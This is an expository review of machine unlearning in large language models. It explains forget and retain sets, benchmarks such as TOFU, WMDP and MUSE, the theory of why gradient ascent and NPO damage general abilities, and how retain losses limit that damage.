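# Why Unlearning Harms a Language Model's General Abilities, and How Well Retain-Set Losses Prevent It

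## Unlearning, forget sets and retain sets

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned and keeps the rest. Most of the work discussed here concerns large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They store what they learn in billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The usual technique is fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training. A developer collects a *forget set* of examples of the content the model should lose, and trains on it. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights at each step so that the model predicts the forget set worse. Most methods add a *retain set* of ordinary examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

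Developers want unlearning for several reasons. Language models memorise parts of their training text, including personal details and passages from copyrighted books, and can reproduce them. European data protection law and a California privacy statute give people a right to have their data deleted, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, cite as the motivation for much of the field. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, note that developers may also want to remove harmful answers and false facts. The most important case for safety is knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Developers mainly guard against its misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found many prompts ("jailbreaks") that get round refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a model without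 the knowledge is safer, since a successful jailbreak then yields nothing useful. They also concede that unlearning inherently reduces what a model can do, and that knowledge of cybersecurity in particular helps defenders as well as attackers.

The cleanest way to remove the influence of some data would be to delete it and retrain the model from scratch. Zhang and colleagues define success by this standard: the unlearned model should behave as if it had never been trained on the forget set. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces the idea to earlier privacy research, where engineers could split the training data into shards, train a separate sub-model on each, and retrain only the affected sub-model after a deletion request. For models with billions or trillions of weights, even partial retraining takes too much compute, and nobody can shard the data of a model that has already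 been trained. The data to delete is also hard to find. A fact about a famous person may come from a great many documents, and *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares finding them all to searching for a needle in a haystack. The makers of most open models also do not release the training text.

Yao and colleagues set a weaker goal for forgetting. The model's answers to unwanted prompts need only move far from the original answers, and nonsense is an acceptable reply to a harmful question if the developer lacks the resources for anything better. They also want the model's output on ordinary prompts to stay as close as possible to the original, which turned out to be harder. When they ran gradient ascent on harmful answers in a small model, OPT-1.3B, the harmful replies stopped after about 1,000 batches. By then, the model responded to a question about which language all Europeans speak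 by repeating the word "Answer".

### Catastrophic forgetting and rehearsal

This problem predates language models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on addition problems involving the number one, then on problems involving the number two. As the network learned the second set, it rapidly lost its ability to solve the first. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens because a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, and training on new examples adjusts them to fit only those examples. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced a method that estimates how much each weight matters for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. A simpler remedy is rehearsal, which mixes earlier examples into the new training. Any change that worsens performance on the earlier examples then raises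 the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce), and later training steps counteract it.

Training on a retain set during unlearning is a form of rehearsal. McCloskey and Cohen's network had only seventeen problems about the number one to remember, few enough to rehearse them all, but a language model has learned from trillions of tokens, and a developer can rehearse only a small fraction of them. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) draw one retain example at random for each forget example, so that the computation needed for unlearning stays proportional to the amount of data to forget. Jin and colleagues warn that any difference between such a small sample and the full training text can affect the model's performance.

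The term "retain set" has a strict and a loose meaning. Zhang and colleagues define it as all the training data apart from the forget set, which is what an ideal retrained model would learn from. In most experiments with real models, it is a modest sample of harmless text that need not come from the original training data. Yao and colleagues, for instance, allow any benign prompts, with answers from people or another model.

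Researchers use several terms for the damage that unlearning causes. Catastrophic forgetting is the general effect, as in the arithmetic network. Zhang and colleagues use *catastrophic collapse* for the rapid ruin of a whole model during unlearning. When they tested gradient ascent alone, the model's general performance quickly fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. The measure of forgetting improved briefly, then fell as well.

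*Collateral forgetting* is narrower. The model still works, but it has lost knowledge outside the forget set that a retrained model would have kept. Jin and colleagues give the example of a model that should forget the novelist Stephen King. It should no longer know who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. They ran gradient ascent on one famous person at a time in Llama 3, Meta's open model with 8 billion weights, and averaged the results over 100 people. The score on neighbouring questions like this one fell from 90.7 to 79.0. Accuracy on a general exam, MMLU, fell only from 65.7% to 64.9%, so a developer who checked the exam alone would have seen almost no harm.

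### The two-part objective

Most unlearning methods fit one template. Training adjusts the weights to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\ell_f(x,y;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\ell_r(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. Each example is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a prompt or the beginning of a text and $y$ is the answer or continuation. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the examples in a set. The function $\ell_f$ is the *forget loss*, which is low when the model has unlearned the example, and $\ell_r$ is the *retain loss*, which is low when the model still handles the example as it should.

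The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. If $\lambda$ is zero, the retain loss does nothing to protect the model's other abilities. If $\lambda$ is very large, the retain loss dominates and the model may barely forget. No theory gives the right value, so researchers usually try several and compare the results.

Methods differ mainly in their choice of the two losses. In gradient ascent, $\ell_f$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y$. A logarithm has no lower bound, so training can keep lowering it indefinitely. Gradient difference (GradDiff) combines this loss with ordinary training on the retain set, and Maini and colleagues' version sets $\lambda$ to 1. Negative preference optimization (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, uses a forget loss whose gradient on an example fades once the model has forgotten it. Representation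 misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from Li and colleagues, works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Its forget loss scrambles the activations on hazardous text, and its retain loss keeps them close to their original values on harmless text.

The formula covers only text in the two sets. If the forget set is about viruses and the retain set is general encyclopaedia text, the objective contains no term for French grammar or for writing computer code. Whether those abilities survive depends on how far the protection from the retain examples extends to them, which only a test on other material can show.

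### The test beds

Researchers rely on a handful of public benchmarks, which differ a good deal in what they can detect. TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, is the most controlled. It contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote the pairs from attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Because the authors are fictitious, the model has no other source for the facts. The data set is also small enough that researchers can fine-tune a reference model on only the remaining authors, which is impractical with real training data. The reference model shows what ideal forgetting would look like.

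*Forget quality* measures the distance from that reference. For each question $q$ about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio:

$$R=\frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The denominator is the probability the model gives to a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer, and the numerator is the average probability of five wrong answers $\hat a_i$ in similar wording. The exponents correct for the length of each answer. For a question about the genre of an author called Carmen Montenegro, the right answer is historical fiction and a wrong one is romance. A model that remembers her has a low ratio. Maini and colleagues then compare the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference model, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Forget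 quality is the p-value of this test. A high value means the test does not detect a difference between the models, and the researchers take 0.05 as the usual threshold. P-values depend on the number of questions. The 1% split has 40 and the 10% split has 400, so the same gap between two models gives a much lower forget quality on the larger split.

*Model utility* measures how well the model keeps what it should not forget. Maini and colleagues test the model on the fictitious authors it should remember, on real authors, and on facts about the world, in order of increasing distance from the forget set. On each, they measure the probability of the right answer, the truth ratio (rescaled so that higher is better), and ROUGE-L, which is how much of the right answer reappears, in order, in the model's output. Utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, which is close to zero if any one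 of them is. Some later work takes a second harmonic mean. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) selects settings by the harmonic mean of utility and forget quality, so a setting scores poorly if it badly damages the model or makes it forget almost nothing.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark of Li and colleagues tests knowledge that models already have. It consists of 3,668 four-choice questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material, because publishing dangerous questions would defeat the benchmark's purpose. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but a high-scoring model is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be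 unable to combine the separate pieces of knowledge.

Li and colleagues use biology papers and documents from GitHub as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set, keeping the WMDP questions for testing. After unlearning, they check whether the model's WMDP score falls while its score on general tests holds steady. They left chemistry out because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability. No reference model exists here, so nobody can say exactly how much related biology knowledge an ideal method would have spared.

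Jin and colleagues built RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) around 200 famous people whom most models know well. The benchmark supplies no forget set or retain set, only the name of each person to be unlearned. In Jin and colleagues' own experiments, the model itself writes the text about each person that it is then trained to unlearn. The benchmark has 13,131 probes of the forgotten knowledge, many in the form of jailbreaks, and 11,379 questions on neighbouring facts, along with tests of reasoning, truthfulness, factual knowledge and fluency. Other researchers often add a retain set. *RepSelect* (2026), for example, unlearned ten people at once and used passages about the next ten on the list as the retain set, with 275 questions about those ten to detect collateral forgetting.

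*MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation, 2024) tests unlearning on news articles and books, the kinds of text that copyright owners complain about. It sets six requirements. The model should not reproduce the forgotten text word for word, answer questions about its content, or reveal that it was in the training data. The model should also keep its performance on the retain set, and the method should still work with larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests. The third requirement guards against excessive forgetting, because an outsider can infer that the developer removed a text if the model's loss on it is abnormally high.

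Results on MUSE also show that a forget score can be misleading by itself. In the comparison on news articles in *GROM* (2026), several methods reduced memorisation of the forget set to zero. But gradient ascent and GradDiff also cut the model's knowledge of the retain set to 0.00 and 0.13, where higher is better. GradDiff includes a retain loss, so using one does not guarantee that the model keeps this knowledge.

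Researchers most often measure general ability with MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced it as an exam for language models, not as a test of unlearning. Students collected the questions from free online sources, covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, and the test portion has roughly 14,000 questions. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets 25%. A fall from 65% to 45% therefore removes half of the knowledge the exam can measure, because the score above chance drops from 40 points to 20, even though the model still answers nearly half the questions correctly.

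MMLU, as usually run, also doesn't test whether a model can write an answer. The software compares the probabilities the model gives to the four options and takes the highest as the model's answer. This is a *likelihood score*, and researchers normally score WMDP the same way. In *free generation*, the model writes the text itself, and each token depends on the tokens it has already produced. TOFU uses ROUGE-L to score text of this kind. Maini and colleagues found that ROUGE-L can fall while the probability of the right answer stays the same, and warn that without it they would miss the point at which a model's written answers deteriorate.

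## Theory: why updates on a narrow forget set spread to other tasks

Gradient ascent on biology papers changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. A short calculation gives the size of the resulting harm for a single step. The effect of hundreds of steps is harder to derive, and researchers have mostly worked it out for linear and logistic models, which are simple enough for proofs.

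### The effect of a single step

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Write $L_f$ for the model's average prediction loss on the forget set and $L_r$ for its average prediction loss on the retain set. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'=\theta+\eta\nabla L_f(\theta)$. A small change in the weights changes any loss by roughly the inner product of that change with the loss's gradient (multiply matching entries and add the results). Therefore

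$$L_r(\theta')-L_r(\theta)\approx\eta\,\langle\nabla L_f(\theta),\nabla L_r(\theta)\rangle$$

*Confess What You Know* (2026) uses this formula to study unlearning in language models. The formula leaves out terms proportional to $\eta^2$, so it holds only for small steps. If the inner product is positive, ascent on the forget set also raises the retain loss. If it is zero, the retain loss does not change to first order, and if it is negative, the retain loss falls.

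The retain loss in the usual objective adds a step of $-\eta\lambda\nabla L_r$. This lowers $L_r$ by about $\eta\lambda\|\nabla L_r\|^2$, as intended. It also changes $L_f$ by about $-\eta\lambda\langle\nabla L_f,\nabla L_r\rangle$, so if the gradients overlap, the step undoes some of the forgetting. According to *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), the inner product also determines the minimum drop in retain performance for a given amount of forgetting, and this minimum rises with the overlap. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) uses the inner product in a diagnostic called the G-effect, building on a 2017 paper by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. At each training step, the G-effect compares the gradient of an unlearning objective with the gradient of a performance measure.

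The inner product is large when two examples use the same features. In one layer of a network, the gradient from a single token is the product of two vectors: the activations $h$ that enter the layer, and a vector $\delta$ that describes how the loss responds to the layer's output. For a forget token and a retain token, the inner product over that layer's weights is

$$(h_f\cdot h_r)\,(\delta_f\cdot\delta_r)$$

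Two tokens therefore interfere in a layer only if their incoming activations overlap and the gradients of their losses with respect to the layer's output also overlap. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to individual directions within a weight matrix. Along any direction where the forget and retain gradients strongly conflict, an update that improves one objective must worsen the other.

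*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between forget and retain gradients in a convolutional network and a ResNet, both common designs for image recognition. Before grokking, the similarity was 0.990 in the first and 0.999 in the second, out of a maximum of 1. Grokking is a late phase of training in which a network that had memorised its training examples starts to do well on new ones. After grokking, the similarity was much lower and selective unlearning was easier.

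Some spread is useful, because a model should forget a fact in every wording, including those absent from the forget set, and this requires the gradients of different wordings to overlap. *Confess What You Know* also applies the formula to deletion requests that cover only part of what the model memorised. An ideal method's updates would overlap strongly with the gradients of restatements of the fact and weakly with those of everything else, but plain gradient ascent controls neither overlap.

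A linear model with two weights illustrates the mechanism. Its prediction for the input $(x_1,x_2)$ is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the forget point is $(1,0)$. A gradient step on this point changes only $w_1$, because $w_2$ has no effect on the prediction there. If the step moves the prediction at $(1,0)$ by 1, it moves the prediction at $(0.8,0.6)$ by 0.8, because that input points mostly in the same direction as the forget point. The prediction at $(0,1)$ does not move.

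Suppose the developer now uses $(0.8,0.6)$ as a retain example and trains until its prediction returns to the original value. This changes the weights by $(-0.64,-0.48)$, along the direction of the example. The forget prediction is now only 0.36 from where it started, so the retain training has undone 64% of the forgetting. It has also moved the prediction at $(0,1)$, which ascent had left unchanged, by $-0.48$. If the developer alternates the two kinds of step until the forget prediction has again moved by 1 and the retain prediction is back at its original value, the total weight change must be $(1,-1.33)$. The prediction at $(0,1)$ then moves by $-1.33$, a larger shift than ascent originally caused at $(0.8,0.6)$. A language model has billions of weights and many more ways to meet both conditions, so the side effect need not be this large. But the retain loss does not itself prevent side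 effects on inputs outside the retain set.

### Why gradient ascent does not stop

A single small step usually does little harm, but gradient ascent has no natural end point because the loss it raises has no upper limit. The prediction loss on an answer with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, which is 4.6 when $p$ is 1%, 9.2 when $p$ is 0.01% and 13.8 when $p$ is one in a million. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the model can keep raising this loss by lowering the raw score of the correct token or by raising the scores of other tokens, neither of which requires it to lose the underlying fact.

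The gradient does not fade during ascent either. Zhang and colleagues show this with a linear classifier. The gradient of the correct class's log-probability with respect to that class's weights is $(1-p)x$, where $x$ is the input and $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct class. In ordinary training $p$ rises towards 1, so the factor $1-p$ shrinks towards zero and learning slows down. Under ascent $p$ falls and the factor grows, from 0.01 when $p$ is 99% to 0.5 when $p$ is 50% and 0.99 when $p$ is 1%. It then stays close to 1 however long training continues, so the updates are largest after the model has forgotten the answer.

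Zhang and colleagues conclude that each step of gradient ascent can move the model's output by a constant amount, so the total movement grows in proportion to the number of steps. The model may come close to the ideal retrained model but then move past it. This would explain why, in their tests of ascent alone, the forgetting score improved briefly before falling along with the other measures.

### The NPO loss and its divergence theorem

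Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from preference optimization, in which developers train a model on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats each forget answer as a rejected answer and drops the preferred one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{b}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{b}\right)\right]$$

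where $p$ is the probability that the current model gives to the forget answer, $q$ is the probability that the original model gave it, and $b$ is a positive number called the inverse temperature. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient on each example is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$W=\frac{2p^{b}}{p^{b}+q^{b}}$$

At the start of unlearning, $p$ equals $q$ and the weight is 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. Once $p$ has fallen to 1% of $q$, the weight is about 0.02 with $b=1$ and about 0.77 with $b=0.1$. As $b$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

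This weight has two limitations. First, it scales an example's gradient without changing its direction, so the inner product with the retain gradient shrinks but keeps its sign. Each example still damages the same abilities, only more slowly. Second, the weight depends on the probability of one exact wording. For an answer of 20 tokens, $p$ reaches 1% of $q$ when the probability of each token has fallen by only about a fifth. The update can therefore become small while the model still retains the fact.

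Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues compares the two speeds in logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into the probability of one of two labels. There are $n_f$ forget examples with $d$ input features each, and the theorem makes the following assumptions:

- There are no more forget examples than features ($n_f\le d$), and the forget inputs are linearly independent.
- The starting weights are bounded in length, and the length of every input lies between two positive constants.
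- The forget inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. The inner product of any two of them is at most a constant divided by $n_f$.
- Training takes plain gradient steps of fixed size $\eta$ on the forget set alone. For NPO, $\eta$ is at most 1.

The theorem measures how far the raw scores on the forget examples have moved from their starting values. After $t$ steps, this distance under gradient ascent lies between two constant multiples of $\eta t/\sqrt{n_f}$. Under NPO it grows like $\sqrt{n_f}\,\log(1+C\eta t/n_f)$ for a constant $C$. Zhang and colleagues describe NPO's divergence as exponentially slower. With $\eta$, $n_f$ and the constants all set to 1, a thousand steps move the scores by 1,000 under ascent and by about 6.9 under NPO.

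The proof tracks the score of each forget example. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, an example's own update affects its score more than the updates from all the other examples combined. Under gradient ascent, the score then falls by a roughly constant amount per step. Under NPO, each step's drop shrinks exponentially with how far the score has already fallen, so the total drop grows logarithmically with the number of steps.

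NPO still diverges in this theorem, but slowly. The theorem has no retain set and describes only how far training on the forget examples moves the model. Whether that movement harms other abilities depends on the overlap. Zhang and colleagues studied retained data in a separate experiment with 200 artificial forget points and 1,000 retain points. They trained only the final weights of a model with 128 fixed random features, and compared its predictions with those of a model retrained without the forget points. Over 2,000 steps, gradient ascent kept drifting away from the retrained model on the retain points, even with a retain loss. NPO with a retain loss drifted slowly and then levelled off. NPO also beat ascent on TOFU, which the next section covers.

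### Statistical dependence between the two sets

Slower gradient ascent is still meant to lower performance on the forget set. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue that this is often the wrong aim, because the forget and retain sets are statistically dependent.

The simplest case Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analyze is a forget set drawn at random from the training data. To a model retrained without these examples, they are new data, so its accuracy on them should match its accuracy on a test set. They prove that the chance of a gap of $\epsilon$ or more between the two accuracies is at most $2\exp(-2|\mathcal{F}|\epsilon^2)$, where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of forget examples. With 1,000 examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. If the retrained model gets 90% of test images right, it also gets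 about 90% of the forgotten images right, so an unlearning method that drives accuracy on the forgotten images to zero moves away from the model it is supposed to imitate.

They then study logistic regression with descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set, which is GradDiff with equal weights. To simplify the algebra, they replace the logistic loss with an exponential one and add a small penalty on large weights. In their first setting, each feature has its own group of examples, and every example in a group supports the same conclusion. Suppose there are 100 training examples, 10 of them to forget, and a feature occurs in 45 of the 90 retained examples and 4 of the 10 forgotten ones. With a penalty of 0.1, their formulas give this feature a weight of 1.32 in the original model and 1.33 in the retrained model, because the feature is slightly more common in the retained examples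 than in the full training set. Descent-ascent lowers the weight to 0.57.

The weight falls because both parts of the objective depend on the same feature. The feature occurs in 50% of the retained examples and 40% of the forgotten ones, so subtracting one from the other leaves a net signal of 10 percentage points. If the feature occurred in 5 of the 10 forgotten examples, the two parts would cancel and the weight would go to zero, although retraining would leave it unchanged. If it occurred in 6, the weight would decrease without bound. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that, over a range of forget-set sizes, the original weight lies between the retrained weight and the descent-ascent weight. In that range, stopping early doesn't help, because even the first step moves the weight away from its retrained value, and it would be better to leave the model unchanged.

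They extend the analysis to two groups of examples whose features partly overlap. They could not solve this case exactly, but a numerical search found a wide range of settings in which descent-ascent again does harm. They also built an example with 14 data points in four clusters, where the goal is to delete two of the four points in one cluster. Retraining without those two points barely changes the model, which classifies 11 of the 12 remaining points correctly. Under descent-ascent, the two deleted points cancel the two that remain beside them, and the model settles on a different boundary that gets 10 of the 12 right. Further training on the retain set does not undo this change.

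A heavier retain loss would fix that particular example, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues reply that someone can construct a similar counterexample for any fixed ratio between the two losses. No ratio is therefore safe for every data set, though a well-chosen one may still work for a given data set.

Their experiments used ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They trained 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models and compared how confidently the two groups classified each image. With most forget sets and settings, ascent and descent-ascent either barely changed the model or badly damaged it. Results depended heavily on the forget set:

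- When the forget set held the images with the most influence on the model's predictions, no run showed any sign of unlearning.
- When it held 10 random images, some runs of plain ascent seemed to succeed, but only with the right learning rate and a well-timed stop. A developer without a retrained model for comparison would not know either.
- With another structured set, some descent-ascent runs worked, at about 25% of the cost of retraining, to forget 0.2% of the data.

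These experiments show that ascent is fragile on images. They support the dependence explanation less directly, because the most influential images also differ from random ones in ways other than their correlation with the retain set.

### Damage near the forgotten examples

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, ask which retained examples suffer. Their clearest result is for linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a label, with normally distributed inputs, more examples than weights and one deleted example $x_f$. After $T$ steps of ascent on that example, they compare the expected squared error on a retained example $x_q$ with that of the retrained model. The excess error is

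$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2\,c\,\sigma^2+O_p(1/n)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the data, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $c$ depends on the deleted example, the step size and $T$ but not on $x_q$. The last term becomes negligible when $n$ is large. In the two-weight example, the retained input $(0.8,0.6)$ would have 64% of the largest excess error possible for an input of length 1, and $(0,1)$ would have almost none.

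The formula contains the square of the overlap, whereas the first-order formula contains a signed inner product. In the proof, the difference arises because the errors on two different examples are nearly uncorrelated in a model that already fits its data, so the signed effects average out to almost nothing and leave a squared term. That term is never negative, so on average ascent harms every retained example that overlaps at all with the deleted one.

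The damage also grows faster in linear regression, because the gradient grows with the error. With a step size of 0.05 and an input of length 1, the error on the deleted example grows by 10% per step and is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. The logistic model of Zhang and colleagues diverges only in proportion to the number of steps, because its gradient has a maximum size. Language models train on the same kind of loss as the logistic model, so the slower rate is more relevant to them.

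Dolgova and Stich also analyse random labelling, which trains the model on random answers for the forget examples. In logistic regression, how much the resulting model differs from a retrained model on a retained example depends on the part of that example that lies in the space spanned by the forget inputs. They then add training on the complete retain set, which would be impractical for a large language model. As training continues indefinitely and the penalty on large weights shrinks to zero, the model comes to agree with the retrained model on every retained training example, but it can still differ on new inputs that overlap with the forgotten ones.

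They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, by making a ResNet-56 unlearn half of its training images of couches. After gradient ascent, accuracy on the whole retain set was 1.3 percentage points below that of the retrained model (98.6% against 99.9%), but accuracy on the remaining couches was 33.1 points below (66.6% against 99.7%). When they made the network unlearn 90% of the couches, the gap grew to 5.1 points on the whole retain set and 66.4 points on the remaining couches. The same pattern held for five other classes, and for a different network on photographs of house numbers.

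Dolgova and Stich attribute the damage to the answers that unlearning pushes the model to give on the forget set. A retrained model still recognises many of the deleted couch images because it has seen other couches, so random or reversed labels contradict what it would predict. Dolgova and Stich instead train a small network on the retained images most similar to the deleted ones and use its predictions as the new targets. This narrowed the gap on the remaining couch images from 33.1 points to 2.2. When they trained the small network on randomly chosen retained images, its predictions on the deleted images no longer matched a retrained model's. The method needs a retain set with examples similar to the forget set, which are easier to find for couches than for scattered facts.

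### From linear models to language models

The three accounts share a mechanism but disagree about what goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient ascent moves the model too fast, and their remedy is to make the updates shrink during training. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that the direction can be wrong from the first step, so shrinking the updates would only delay the harm. Dolgova and Stich propose to keep training on the forget set but with different answers. The accounts disagree partly because they judge success differently. Zhang and colleagues' theorem on NPO uses distance from the original model, while the other two papers use distance from a retrained one.

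The first-order formula applies to language models, as it does to any model trained by gradients. The unfading push also carries over, at least to a language model's final layer, which is a linear classifier over tokens much like the one Zhang and colleagues analyse. The rates in Theorem 2 are less certain to carry over, because the theorem assumes plain gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues trained their own language models with AdamW, which rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradients. They note that AdamW is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss, so a uniformly smaller NPO gradient need not produce smaller steps. Some of NPO's benefit in practice probably comes from the retain loss gaining influence relative to the forget loss as the forget push fades.

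The assumption that inputs are nearly orthogonal also fits text poorly, because passages on one subject share vocabulary and all passages share grammar. In the logistic model, every update is a combination of the forget inputs, so ascent would never change the prediction for an input orthogonal to all of them. That model cannot explain why unlearning a few fictitious authors would make a language model write gibberish. Features common to most text probably explain it. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) models the gradient of a forget text as a sum over its tokens, in which a few tokens carry the knowledge to be removed and the rest mostly add noise that interferes with what the model should keep. A sentence about a virus consists largely of ordinary words, and ascent lowers their probability too. Linear models with one prediction per example omit this effect, so they probably understate how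 far the damage spreads.

The argument about random forget sets applies only to skills that a model can learn from other examples, such as recognising couches. Nobody can work out a fictitious author's birthplace from facts about other authors, so a model retrained without that author should do badly on the question. On TOFU, lowering the probability of the answer is therefore right at first, but it can go too far. Hazardous biology is an intermediate case, because a model could infer part of it from ordinary textbooks. Deployed models would also get questions that need both the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be retained. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) cites an argument by Thaker and colleagues that tests which keep forget and retain questions separate can overstate progress for this reason.

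Overlap between the forget and retain sets is not always severe. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) analyses classifiers in which the internal features of each class cluster tightly around their own centre. If those centres stay fixed, the best last layer under gradient ascent reverses the weights of the forgotten class and barely changes the others. The features of the forgotten class remain in place, however, and a simple classifier based on distance to the class centres still recognised many of the forgotten images. In this setting, the other classes suffer little damage partly because the forgetting is shallow.

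Neither *Ascent Fails to Forget* nor *Forgetting Has Neighbors* tests a language model. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues list the simplicity of their models as a key limitation and say that more complex models might avoid the problem. They also warn that MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is a poor test of unlearning because so many of its images are near-duplicates. Dolgova and Stich use MNIST for an illustration, but they delete an entire digit, which also removes its near-duplicates.

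The RWKU results described earlier fit the locality account, since gradient ascent did far more damage on neighbouring questions than on MMLU. But Jin and colleagues had no retrained model to compare against, so their figures cannot show how much of the loss an ideal method would have avoided.

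## Experiments that vary the loss: how retain terms work and how far they help

Most methods rely on a retain loss to limit the damage that the forget loss does. The retain loss can compare the model's output with correct answers or with the original model's output, or it can compare the two models' internal activations. Training can also treat the retain loss as a constraint and keep it below a set limit. The choice affects which abilities the loss protects and when in training it takes effect.

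### Cross-entropy on retain data

The simplest retain loss is cross-entropy, the loss of ordinary language-model training:

$$\ell_r(x,y;\theta)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. GradDiff uses this loss as its retain loss.

In a GradDiff step, the first-order effects of the forget loss and the retain loss add up. With $g_f$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the prediction loss on the two sets and $\eta$ for the step size, the totals are roughly

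$$\Delta L_r\approx\eta\left(\langle g_f,g_r\rangle-\lambda\|g_r\|^2\right),\qquad \Delta L_f\approx\eta\left(\|g_f\|^2-\lambda\langle g_f,g_r\rangle\right)$$

A good step raises $L_f$ without raising $L_r$. If the gradients overlap positively, this happens only when the retain weight falls inside a window:

$$s\rho\;\le\;\lambda\;<\;\rho/s$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients and $\rho=\|g_f\|/\|g_r\|$ is the ratio of their sizes. If the similarity is 0.5 and the forget gradient is ten times the larger, any weight from 5 to 20 works. If the similarity is 0.99, the window shrinks to between 9.9 and 10.1. The window also moves during training. If the ratio in the first example drops from 10 to 2, the window becomes 1 to 4, and a weight of 5 that worked earlier now reverses the forgetting.

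When the model does not already know the retain answers, a cross-entropy retain loss teaches them. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. In one experiment, the retain set held questions about related topics. The original model answered 27.7% of these questions correctly, and after NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss it answered 76.5%. On new questions from the same range of topics, its accuracy fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. GradDiff showed the same pattern, rising from 27.7% to 44.9% on the training questions and falling from 36.0% to 13.6% on the new ones. A developer who watched only the retain loss would have thought the model was improving.

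### Divergence from the original model

The alternative is to ask the model to keep behaving as it did before, including its mistakes. The untouched model then becomes the baseline. One way to measure the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token is $\sum_i P_i\log(P_i/Q_i)$. The retain loss adds it up over the tokens of a retain text:

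$$\ell_r(x,y;\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. The text $y$ need not be a correct answer, since it only supplies the positions at which to compare the two models. Yao and colleagues used a loss of this kind.

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, use the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence instead. It compares each distribution with their average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

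$$\mathrm{JS}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. A retain loss that uses either divergence needs the original model's outputs on the retain set. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer can compute these outputs once and store them, which avoids keeping two models in memory.

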